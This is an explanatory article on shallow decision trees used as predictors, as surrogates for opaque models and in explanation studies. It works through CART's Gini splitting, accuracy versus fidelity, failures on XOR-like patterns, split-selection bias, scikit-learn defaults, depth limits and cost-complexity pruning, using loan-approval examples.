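# Shallow decision trees as simple surrogate models: CART, Gini splitting, depth limits and their use in explanation studies

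## Decision trees, opaque models and the three jobs a tree is given

A decision tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions to make a prediction about a case, such as a patient, a house or a loan application. The prediction can be a category, such as "healthy" or "ill", or a number, such as a price. Decision trees are a form of machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many machine-learning models are hard for anyone to read, but a small decision tree fits on one page. Researchers have relied on this for decades in trying to explain AI systems.

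Suppose a bank has records of several thousand past loans. Each record lists the applicant's yearly income, existing debt, age and postcode, and whether the applicant repaid the loan. Income, debt, age and postcode are *features*, the facts about a case that a model may use. "Repaid" and "defaulted" are the *classes*, the categories that the model has to predict. The past loans are the *training data*. A program searches these records for questions that separate the people who repaid from the people who defaulted, and it arranges the questions in a tree. The first question is "is income at most 30,000?" If the answer is yes, the applicant goes left, to the question "is debt at most 5,000?" If the answer is no, the applicant goes right, to the question "is debt at most 40,000?" On both sides, the prediction is "will repay" if the answer to the debt question is yes and "will default" if it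 is no. The bank lends to the applicants who are predicted to repay.

An applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 55,000 goes right at the first question, because her income is above 30,000. Her debt is above 40,000, so she arrives at "will default", and the bank turns her down. Each question is a *split*, and each end point is a *leaf*. The *depth* of the tree is the number of questions on the longest route from top to leaf, here two. Her route also gives the rule that an applicant with income above 30,000 and debt above 40,000 will default. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats a rule of this kind as the explanation of a tree's prediction. Anyone with the tree can also see that she would have got the loan if she had owed 15,000 less.

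Depth matters because a tree can double in width at every level. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves and 2^*d* − 1 splits, so depth 2 allows four leaves and three splits, depth 4 allows sixteen and fifteen, and depth 10 allows 1,024 and 1,023. Even in the depth-10 tree, the prediction for a single applicant depends on at most ten questions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed to this gap between the size of a tree and the length of one path, and suggested that following one prediction may be a different kind of understanding from grasping the whole tree.

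### Opaque models

Decision trees are usually contrasted with opaque models, or black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for models too complicated for any human to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Neural networks are the standard example of the complicated kind, since a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*).

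A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is also opaque, although every part of it is a tree. The statistician Leo Breiman graded both in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but considered them good, not great, predictors. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because a vote among a hundred trees is too hard to trace. Much of the work on shallow trees tries to avoid this trade-off between interpretability and prediction.

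### Three jobs for a tree

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published the standard method for building trees, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), in 1984. CART trees are predictors in their own right. In 1996 two pairs of researchers used trees to approximate other models. Craven and Shavlik introduced Trepan, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a tree from its outputs, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Breiman and Shang published "born-again trees", which also learn from another model's outputs. In the 2010s researchers began to test explanations on people in earnest. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), for instance, online participants worked through trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums that yield a probability) and neural networks by hand. Some later experiments gave the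 tree another role, using it as the AI system itself.

A tree can be the model that makes real decisions, a copy that describes another model, or material for an experiment. Trees are called "interpretable" in all three jobs, but the word means something different in each, and Lipton found that it has no agreed technical meaning.

**The tree as the deployed model.** If the bank uses the tree above to make its lending decisions, "interpretable" means that a person can follow the model that makes them. Age and postcode do not appear in the tree, so neither can change a decision. Rudin argues for such models on the grounds that they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes.

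Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write that deploying a readable model often means sacrificing some accuracy. Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. Craven and Shavlik, however, found a gap on a data set of 303 heart patients, where trees learned directly from the data were right 71.0% of the time and neural networks 84.5%. Rudin would probably object to this comparison, since she thinks it unrealistic to run algorithms once over a fixed data set without using the results to improve the data. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the data set, so a practitioner has to measure it each time.

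**The tree as a surrogate.** Here the bank lends using an opaque model and wants a readable account of it. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure. The bank trains the opaque model on the true outcomes, runs it over the same cases, and fits a tree to its predictions instead of the outcomes. The bank then uses the opaque model to make decisions and the tree to explain them. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly describes a surrogate as an understandable proxy for an opaque system, often a decision tree or a list of rules.

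"Interpretable" now describes the tree and only indirectly the model that decides. If age is missing from a surrogate tree, the opaque model may still use age in a way that the tree is too small to represent, or income may track age closely enough for the tree to split on income instead. Rudin argues that a second model can reproduce nearly all of a black box's answers while relying on different features. She also argues that no surrogate can match its original perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. State and colleagues count reasoning about a surrogate tree as reasoning about the black box only if the two agree closely enough.

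Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency is the extent to which people can directly understand a model's own structure, and decision trees are among their examples. Explainability covers techniques that account for a model's predictions, usually after training, and their examples include surrogate models. A tree can therefore fall under either term, so readers of a paper have to check whether its tree is the model itself or a surrogate for another model.

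A decision tree can stand in for the AI system in studies of how people respond to AI explanations. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, used a tree that approved or refused invented loan applications with five features: income, credit score, employment status, education and the amount requested. Participants compared suggested changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and said which they would rather make. The researchers chose a tree because an opaque model would have required opaque methods for generating the suggestions, and they would have lost control over what participants saw. They labelled the applications using their own rules, so the tree's 99.15% accuracy on held-out applications shows that it recovered those rules and has no bearing on real lending.

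In this job, the tree stands in for the opaque system under study, and the researcher needs to be able to read it to explain exactly why each participant got each answer. Participants may never see the tree, though some studies show them parts of it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, describes one that used the paths of an underlying tree to answer "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" questions. Researchers can't tell from reading the tree whether people react to it as they would to the opaque system.

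### Accuracy and fidelity

Judging a surrogate tree requires two measures that are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a model's prediction matches the true outcome. *Fidelity* is the share in which a surrogate's prediction matches that of the model it describes. Craven and Shavlik defined them this way in 1996, and Renard and colleagues used the same definitions more than twenty years later.

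Suppose the bank checks ten old loans, and its opaque model predicted six of them correctly and four wrongly. The surrogate tree agrees with the model on nine of the ten, including all four mistakes. On the remaining loan, the model was right and the tree is wrong. The tree's fidelity is therefore 90%, but its accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The tree is useless as a predictor but describes the bank's model rather well, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the model's errors.

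The same pattern appears, less starkly, in real data. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest on a prostate cancer data set with 97 cases, then extracted a tree from it. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model misses positive cases or raises false alarms. The forest scored 0.749 against the true outcomes, and the tree scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. A reader who saw only the second score might think the tree was good at predicting cancer.

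The two measures constrain each other, because a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the original's by no more than the share of cases on which the two models disagree. In the heart data, Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases and were right on 81.8%, against the networks' 84.5%. A tree can also be right where the original model is wrong. Renard and colleagues trained a forest of 200 trees to predict from 134 economic indicators whether US unemployment would fall in a given month. On average, the forest was right 82% of the time, while a Trepan tree with one-condition splits was right 75% of the time and agreed with the forest 74% of the time. Given these averages, the tree must have been right where the forest was wrong in roughly one month in ten, which raised its accuracy and lowered its fidelity.

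### Global and local surrogates

A *global* surrogate approximates the opaque model over the whole range of cases, while a *local* surrogate approximates it only near one case. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) describes decision trees as widely used global surrogates and gives LIME as an example of a local method. LIME, which dates from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the opaque model's predictions for them and fits a simple model to the results.

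If the bank's opaque model holds applicants under 25 to a much stricter debt limit, a depth-2 tree fitted to all applicants may well miss it. The tree has only three splits, and if it uses none of them on age, it averages the young applicants in with everyone else. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes in this way. A local tree fitted around one 23-year-old applicant could pick up the stricter limit, but it would not show how the model treats a 50-year-old. Bastani and colleagues also object that a data scientist has to check local explanations one prediction at a time, whereas one global tree can expose a fault in the model as a whole.

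A tree with a narrower scope does not necessarily match the model more closely. Researchers measure local fidelity by sampling near the case. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, generated 50,000 artificial cases within a set distance and computed the typical gap between the two models' predicted probabilities. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the local fidelity of ordinary trees dropped sharply as the neural network under study grew more complex. The paper attributes this to each split cutting straight across a single feature, while a deep network's boundaries curve. It was promoting a rival surrogate with softer splits, which could have biased the comparison, but the geometric argument does not depend on that comparison.

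A global tree can also explain a single case, since the applicant's path through it gives a rule. But a fidelity figure for the whole tree is an average, so a tree that agrees with its model on 90% of cases may contain a leaf where the two agree far less often. State and colleagues therefore attach a fidelity to each leaf, defined as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the tree for cases that reach that leaf.

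### Why researchers choose shallow trees

Researchers who choose shallow trees tend to give the same few reasons. A person can work through one by hand, which is close to what Lipton calls *simulatability*, the ability to step through every calculation from the input in reasonable time. Billa et al. (2026) limit the depth of their trees for this reason in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. According to Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, trees are also quick enough to fit that developers can test many settings automatically. They compare features with thresholds instead of using an equation, and they can handle features that interact, such as the bank's debt limit that changes with income. A tree also shows which features it uses, and their positions give a rough ranking. For surrogates in particular, Bastani and colleagues add that trees are flexible enough to approximate complicated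 models yet structured enough to read.

Most of these are claims about human readers, and not everyone accepts them. Renard and colleagues state that domain experts universally consider trees interpretable, but add that the number of nodes must stay below some threshold, that this limit may reduce predictive performance, and that surrogates in general can give a false sense of simplicity. Lipton denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

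There is also no agreement on how shallow a tree needs to be. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit for a person of normal cognition at depth 2 with four leaves, the size of the bank's tree. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate* describes a surrogate-tree function for the statistical language R whose default depth is also 2. Craven and Shavlik allowed their trees fifteen splits, and the tree that Bastani and colleagues showed to graduate students had 31 nodes, or fifteen splits as well. Molnar would call only the simplest models, such as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", "if at all".

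## How CART grows a tree with the Gini criterion

CART grows a tree from the top down. It starts with all the training cases in one group, finds the single question that best separates the classes, divides the cases by their answers, and then does the same inside each of the two new groups. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) traces this method back to AID, a 1963 program that predicted numbers, and THAID, its 1972 counterpart for classes. CART's main novelty was to grow a large tree and then cut branches off it, whereas AID used a rule to decide when to stop growing.

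### The search for a split

Suppose the bank now has 800 past loans, of which 400 ended in repayment and 400 in default. CART does the following:

1. For each feature, sort the cases by value and list the possible thresholds. The version in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, puts a threshold midway between neighbouring values, so applicants with incomes of 29,000 and 31,000 give rise to the question "is income at most 30,000?"
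2. For each threshold, divide the cases into those at or below it and those above it, and score how well this separates the classes.
3. Keep the feature and threshold with the best score.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 inside the left group and inside the right group, using only the cases in that group.
5. Stop dividing a group when all its cases belong to one class, or when it reaches a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases.
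6. Label each leaf with the most common class among its training cases.

With 800 applicants, a feature has at most 799 thresholds, so the bank's four features give at most 3,196 candidates for the top split. Checking them takes little work because, once the applicants are sorted by income, raising the threshold past one of them moves a single case from the right group to the left, and the program only has to update its counts. The tree can split on the same feature again further down with a new threshold, as the bank's tree does with debt. Each leaf stores a label and the class shares of its training cases, which scikit-learn reports as probabilities. If 90 of the 100 applicants in a leaf repaid, the leaf gives a 0.9 chance of repayment.

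Step 3 makes the method greedy. CART never reconsiders a split, and it doesn't check whether a worse split now would allow a much better one later. It works this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the data grow. According to scikit-learn's guide, greedy growth cannot guarantee the best tree. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) presents the greedy choice as an attempt to keep trees small, since a tree should need fewer splits if each one removes as much disorder as it can.

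### Gini impurity and the score of a split

The usual measure of disorder is Gini impurity. For a group of cases, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the group in class 1, and so on. The sum of squares is the chance that two cases drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same class, so the Gini impurity is the chance that they belong to different ones. A group with 400 repayers and 400 defaulters has an impurity of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible value with two classes. A group that is 90% repayers has 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and a group with only one class has 0. The Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality has a different formula.

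To score a split, CART averages the impurities of the two new groups, weighted by size, and subtracts the result from the impurity of the group it divided. It chooses the split with the largest drop, which is also the one with the lowest weighted impurity because every candidate starts from the same group. Many statisticians call the impurity the "Gini index" and the drop the "Gini gain", while some computer scientists use "Gini impurity" for the weighted average after a split.

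Take two candidate questions for the bank's 800 loans, with the counts given as (repaid, defaulted):

| | Left group | Right group | Misclassified | Weighted Gini | Drop from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (300, 100) | (100, 300) | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Split B | (200, 400) | (200, 0) | 25% | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Under split A, both groups have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so each has an impurity of 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375, and the weighted average is also 0.375. Under split B, the left group of 600 has shares of one third and two thirds, so its impurity is 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.444. The right group contains only repayers, so its impurity is 0. The weighted average is 600/800 × 0.444 + 200/800 × 0 = 0.333, which is lower than 0.375, so CART chooses split B.

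As a complete tree, either split would misclassify 200 applicants. Split B puts 200 applicants in a group that needs no further splitting, and all its mistakes are in the other group, where one good split could remove them. Split A leaves 100 mistakes in each group, so both groups need another good split. This difference is large when the tree may have only two or three splits in total.

Counting mistakes also often gives a useful split a score of zero. Suppose a group has 300 repayers and 100 defaulters, and a question divides it into (200, 0) and (100, 100). There are 100 mistakes both before and after the split, so its score is zero, although it has separated out 200 safe applicants. The weighted Gini impurity falls from 0.375 to 0.25. With two classes, Gini impurity equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. This function is curved everywhere, so the weighted impurity drops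 whenever the two groups have different class shares. The error rate consists of two straight lines that meet at p = 0.5, so it drops only if the two groups have different majorities.

CART can be followed from start to finish on the small data set in Wilhelm and Zweig's *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024), in which an invented bank lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins. The data contain six elves, three of whom earn that much, and four ogres, two of whom do. Three of the ten therefore get credit, and the Gini impurity at the root is 1 − (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.42. A split on salary gives a weighted Gini of 0.24 and a split on species gives 0.30, so CART splits on salary first. The five low earners are all refused and form a leaf. A split on species then separates the five high earners into three elves who get credit and two ogres who don't, which completes the tree at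 depth 2.

A tree that starts with species would make exactly the same predictions, so the order of the questions here depends on the mix of cases in the data. CART starts with salary because there are fewer high-earning ogres (two) than low-earning elves (three). With two more high-earning ogres, the scores would be 0.286 for salary and 0.25 for species, and CART would put species at the top, even though the bank's rule was the same.

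### Squared error and entropy

People often describe CART as "the Gini method", which is only half right. Gini impurity needs classes. When the outcome is a number, such as the price of a house, CART grows a regression tree, in which each leaf predicts the average of its training cases and the impurity of a group is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. For this case, *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) gives a convenient formula. At the top of the tree, the drop that a split achieves is

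(share of cases on the left) × (share on the right) × (difference between the two averages)²

A good split therefore produces groups whose averages lie far apart, without making one of the groups tiny.

For outcomes with two classes, variance and Gini impurity give the same tree. If repayment is coded as 1 and default as 0, a group's average is its share of repayers, p, and its variance is p(1 − p), half its Gini impurity. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 for split A and 0.75 × 0.25 × (1/3 − 1)² = 0.083 for split B. These are half the Gini drops in the table, and halving every score doesn't change which is largest. The choice between regression and classification trees matters when the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as an opaque model's predicted probability of repayment, because a regression tree can use the difference between 0.55 and 0.95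 while a classification tree would treat both as "will repay".

The main alternative to Gini for classification is entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), which Ross Quinlan's tree programs ID3 and C4.5 made popular. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a pure group. The drop in weighted entropy from a split is called information gain. Scikit-learn's guide shows that choosing splits by entropy is equivalent to minimising the log loss of the tree's probabilities, which rises very steeply when the tree is confident and wrong. Choosing splits by Gini is equivalent to minimising their squared error, which penalises such mistakes less.

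Gini and entropy usually select the same split. For the splits above, the weighted entropy is 0.811 for A and 0.689 for B, so both criteria select B. They can disagree when a split isolates a pure group of moderate size. If B instead yielded (150, 0) and (250, 400), its weighted Gini would be 0.385, slightly worse than A's 0.375, but its weighted entropy would be 0.781, better than A's 0.811. Gini would then select A, and entropy would select B. As the size of the pure group in B varies, the criteria disagree only when it has between 133 and 159 members.

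It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. The figure usually given, about 2% of cases, appears in Ole's *Gain Ratio vs. Gini*, a thread on the user forum of the data-mining program RapidMiner, which credits it to the conclusions of a linked paper. That is weak evidence, and any such percentage depends on which splits one counts. Still, researchers have compared the two criteria many times on real data without finding a clear winner, and the faults below affect both, so the choice between Gini and entropy is probably among the less important ones for a shallow tree.

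### A pattern that no first split can find

Suppose that each of the bank's 800 applicants earns in either pounds or euros and borrows in either pounds or euros, with 200 applicants in each of the four combinations. Those who borrow in the currency they earn repay, while the others are exposed to the exchange rate and default.

For the first split, CART can use either the currency of income or the currency of the loan. Of the 400 applicants who earn in pounds, 200 repaid and 200 defaulted, and the same is true of the 400 who earn in euros. Splitting by income currency therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, and so does splitting by loan currency. Yet a tree of depth 2 that uses both currencies would classify every applicant correctly. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive-or (XOR) because the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

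Age has nothing to do with repayment in this example, but among 800 people some age threshold will, by chance, divide them into groups with slightly different repayment rates. The drop in Gini impurity from that split will be tiny but above zero, so CART puts age at the top. If the user has limited the tree to depth 2, CART can then split each half on only one of the two currency questions, and the tree predicts repayment little better than a coin toss.

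*Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) gives a version with two numerical features, in which the cases fill a square and the classes form a two-by-two chessboard. The first greedy cut falls at a random place, and the next cuts split the other feature at its middle. The resulting depth-2 tree almost always makes errors, while a tree forced to begin at the midpoint makes none. For instance, if the first cut falls at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the tree misclassifies the strip between those values, which is a fifth of the square.

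The scikit-learn guide lists XOR among the concepts that trees do not express easily. For two features this puts the blame in the wrong place, since four leaves are enough. The trouble is in the search. (For an odd-or-even rule over ten features, the guide is right, because the tree would need all 1,024 leaves of depth 10.)

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, generalized this example. They consider data with many independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, where the outcome depends on only a few of them. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, any outcome can be written as a sum of terms, each a product of features. XOR is the single term x₁x₂. The result depends on whether the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. This is possible for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, since x₁ and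 x₂ add one feature each and the last term adds only x₃. It is impossible for XOR, because its only term adds two features at once.

If an outcome fails this test, the number of training cases CART needs grows exponentially with the number of features. If it passes, and the sizes of the terms do not happen to cancel, the number grows only logarithmically. The tree that best fits the training data needs only the logarithmic number in both cases, so the extra requirement comes from growing the tree greedily. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the fact that x₁ gives no signal until the tree has split on x₂, and vice versa. Pruning the tree differently or combining many such trees in a random forest doesn't help.

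CART also needs many cases when a feature has only a weak effect of its own. In αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the effect of x₁ on its own has size α. As α shrinks, the number of cases CART needs rises at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit, so reducing α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about a hundred.

This result concerns idealised data, and Tan and colleagues concede that evenly balanced yes-or-no features are unlikely to describe any real data set. Imbalance helps CART. If 60% of the bank's applicants borrow in pounds, whatever currency they earn in, those who earn in pounds repay 60% of the time and those who earn in euros 40%, so a first split on earning currency reduces the Gini impurity. Several proofs that CART works rest on a condition named *sufficient impurity decrease*, which, according to *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), requires the best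 split at every point in the tree to cut the variance by a constant factor. Balanced XOR violates this condition at the first split. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) analyses CART's error on data that satisfy it.

Some tree programs look further ahead than CART. Loh's GUIDE tests pairs of features when no single feature is significantly linked to the outcome. If it detects a pair, it tries splitting on the two features in each order and keeps the order that removes more impurity. It should find the two currencies in the loan data.

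Surrogate trees carry an additional risk because the opaque model may have learned the kind of pattern that CART misses. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a small neural network can learn XOR from a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of features. A tree that CART fits to such a network could omit the pattern even when a depth-2 tree could represent it.

### Features with many thresholds

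The search also favours features that offer many possible splits. By Loh's count, a numerical feature with *n* distinct values offers *n* − 1 splits. For a feature made of unordered categories, such as postcode area, the original CART can send any subset of the categories to the left, so *m* categories offer 2^(*m* − 1) − 1 splits. Ten categories give 511 splits and twenty give 524,287. A useless feature with many splits is more likely to have one that scores well by chance. Breiman and his co-authors acknowledged this bias in their 1984 book.

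Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, used a simulation to measure CART's bias in selecting features. They generated 120 cases with a coin-toss outcome and five features unrelated to it: one continuous, and four with two, four, ten and twenty categories. An unbiased method should select all five equally often. Over 1,000 runs, the standard CART program in R selected them very unequally, favoring those with more categories. Conditional inference trees, a later method that selects features by statistical test, showed no such preference.

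In another version of the simulation, the two-category feature did predict the outcome, which had a 30% chance of occurring in one category and 70% in the other. A forest of CART trees misclassified 40.3% of new cases and a forest of conditional inference trees 34.9%, while the best possible rule would have misclassified 30%. The bias can therefore reduce accuracy as well as mislead a reader.

Missing values cause a related problem. In *Unbiased split selection for classification trees based on the Gini Index* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and Augustin show that even a useless feature achieves an average drop of G/N at any fixed threshold, where G is the true impurity and N is the number of cases whose value for that feature is known. With balanced classes and all 800 incomes on record, this comes to 0.5/800, or about 0.0006. If only 100 incomes are on record, it is 0.005, eight times as much.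 The scores of the sparser feature also vary more, which gives it more chances of an extreme value. Fewer known values mean fewer thresholds too, and this works in the opposite direction, but Strobl's *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms* (2005) concludes that the first two effects win and that features with many gaps come out ahead. She adds that the same mechanisms apply to information gain. The argument concerns programs that score each feature only on the cases with known values, as the original CART does. (CART also uses "surrogate splits", backup questions for cases with a missing value. They have nothing to do with surrogate trees.)

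The G/N formula suggests that chance splits are a greater risk in small nodes. At the top of a tree grown on 800 loans, a chance drop of 0.0006, or even several times that, is far too small to compete with a split like B, whose drop is 0.167. In a node of 20 cases deep in the tree, the average chance drop is 0.025 at a single threshold, and the search picks the largest drop among many candidate splits. A shallow tree grown on plenty of data is therefore less exposed to chance splits than a deep one, unless the real signals are weak or a feature has an enormous number of categories.

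The bias matters for explanation because people read the top split as the most important feature. If the bank includes postcode area with twenty values, postcode may reach the top of a tree partly because it offers so many possible splits. That number depends on how the feature is coded. Scikit-learn's version of CART doesn't accept unordered categories, so the user has to turn them into numbers. Numbering the areas from 1 to 20 gives 19 thresholds but puts the areas in an arbitrary order. Using twenty yes-or-no columns gives twenty splits. Both are far fewer than the 524,287 ways to divide twenty unordered areas into two groups. A feature's absence from the tree can mislead too, since the tree may split on income instead of age when the two are closely related. Loh traces this problem to the early days of AID.

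The standard remedy is to separate the choice of feature from the choice of threshold, which CART makes together. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019) compares methods that select the feature first and then search for its best threshold, such as conditional inference trees and GUIDE. Strobl, Boulesteix and Augustin keep the Gini search but rank each feature by how unlikely its best drop in impurity would be if the feature were unrelated to the outcome. Loh notes that this kind of correction works only for ordered features and takes more computing time.

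### What scikit-learn does by default

Many researchers grow their trees with scikit-learn, whose default settings do not produce shallow ones. According to the documentation of its *DecisionTreeClassifier*, the program splits by Gini and searches all thresholds of all features. It sets no depth limit, splits groups as small as two cases, allows leaves with one case and does no pruning. On the bank's 800 loans, it would keep splitting until every leaf was pure, which could take hundreds of leaves. The documentation warns that trees grown with these settings can be very large. The simplest way to get a readable tree is to limit its depth with the parameter *max_depth*.

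By default, the program accepts a split even if it doesn't reduce impurity at all. This means the tree can learn patterns like XOR, where the first split brings no reduction but later ones do. Raising the minimum reduction above zero to avoid pointless splits would stop the currency tree at its root, leaving one leaf that predicts the same outcome for everybody.

The program shuffles the order of the features before each split, even when it will examine all of them, and picks at random among splits that achieve the same drop in impurity. Two runs on identical data can therefore put different features at the top of the tree. A researcher who plans to show the tree to people should fix the *random_state* parameter to make the result repeatable. Trying a few other values first can show whether the top of the tree changes.

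## Choosing the depth limit

A tree with a depth limit of *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves. The table lists this maximum for limits of 1 to 5, and its last column shows how many of the bank's 800 past loans each leaf would hold if the loans were spread evenly.

| Depth limit | Most leaves | Most splits | Most features used for one case | Loans per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 200 |
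| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 5 | 25 |

Each extra level can halve the number of training examples in a leaf. Suppose that 60% of the applicants who belong in a certain leaf repay their loans. If the leaf holds 400 past loans, repayers will almost certainly be in the majority, and the leaf will be labelled correctly. If it holds 25, there is a 15% chance that defaulters will outnumber repayers, and the tree will then predict default for every later applicant who reaches that leaf, although most of them would repay.

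### Additive and nested rules

The accuracy lost to a depth limit depends on the pattern in the data. Suppose one bank lends to an applicant exactly when she has at least three of five things in her favour, such as savings or a steady job. Another bank checks five conditions in order. It refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment, then accepts anyone with a guarantor, then refuses anyone out of work, then accepts anyone who owns a home, then refuses anyone with past arrears, and accepts whoever is left. Suppose also that, in both cases, each of the five features is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The table gives the share of applicants on whom a tree agrees with the bank, using the best possible trees for the first rule and trees that check the conditions in order for the second.

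| Depth limit | "At least three of five" | Five conditions in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.75% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 68.75% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 81.25% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 81.25% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100%, with 20 leaves | 100%, with 6 leaves |

The three-of-five rule can be stated in one sentence, but an exact tree for it needs 20 leaves and 19 splits. The rule is additive, meaning that each feature adds something to a total. A tree cannot store a total, so it needs a separate branch for each route to the same count. An applicant with savings but no job and an applicant with a job but no savings both have one point out of two, but they sit in different branches, and each branch needs its own copy of the splits on the other three features. Under the nested rule, half of the remaining applicants are classified at each split, so the tree is a single chain and most applicants reach a leaf early.

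The table also shows that agreement does not always rise with depth. Under the three-of-five rule, an applicant with one point after two questions has an even chance of getting the loan, so a guess made after the second question is no more accurate than one made after the first. A researcher who added levels until the tree stopped improving would stop at depth 1 and miss the gain at depth 3.

Experiments on artificial data show the same weakness. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) generated cases whose class depended on a weighted sum of the features. CART without a depth limit predicted these classes more accurately than the best trees of limited depth, but its trees were much larger. Adding more data made them larger still and improved accuracy only slightly.

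A depth limit can be especially restrictive for behavioural and text data, where very many features each matter a little. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, discuss earlier research that predicted personal traits from Facebook "likes" of 55,814 pages, of which the average user had liked 170. A depth-5 tree could use at most 31 of those pages, and at most five for any one user. Ramon and colleagues therefore group the pages into broader categories before fitting a tree, so that each split covers more people. If a rule is additive, a table of points may be easier to read than any tree. Vidal and Ferry count such scoring systems among transparent models.

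### Limits on leaves, leaf size and cost

A depth limit controls only the longest path through the tree. A researcher can also cap the number of leaves and let the depth vary, so that the splits go where they help most. With scikit-learn's *max_leaf_nodes* parameter, the program always splits the group that offers the largest drop in impurity next. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of leaves, rather than the depth, as the main measure of a tree's interpretability.

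A minimum leaf size sets how many cases must support each prediction, which also limits depth indirectly. With 800 applicants, the deepest leaves of the exact three-of-five tree hold 25 people each, so a minimum of 50 would rule them out and limit agreement with the bank to 81.25%.

To decide which branches to cut off a large tree, CART uses a method that Breiman and his co-authors called cost-complexity pruning. It gives every tree *T* a score that combines its errors with its size:

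cost(*T*) = *R*(*T*) + α × (number of leaves)

Here *R*(*T*) is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and α is a price per leaf. (Scikit-learn uses the weighted impurity of the leaves for *R* and names the price *ccp_alpha*.) If α is 0.01, then among 800 loans a branch has to remove at least eight errors for each leaf it adds. Pruning works as follows:

1. Grow the tree until its leaves are pure or nearly so.
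2. For each branch, find the price at which it stops being worth keeping. This is the rise in *R* from replacing the branch with a single leaf, divided by the number of leaves this saves.
3. Replace the branch with the lowest such price, work out the prices again, and repeat until only one leaf remains.

The result is a series of ever smaller trees, each of which is the cheapest way to prune the original tree over some range of prices. For the three-of-five rule, the series looks like this:

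| Price per leaf from which this tree is cheapest | Leaves | Depth | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.010 | 14 | 5 | 93.75% |
| 0.016 | 6 | 3 | 81.25% |
| 0.031 | 2 | 1 | 68.75% |
| 0.188 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

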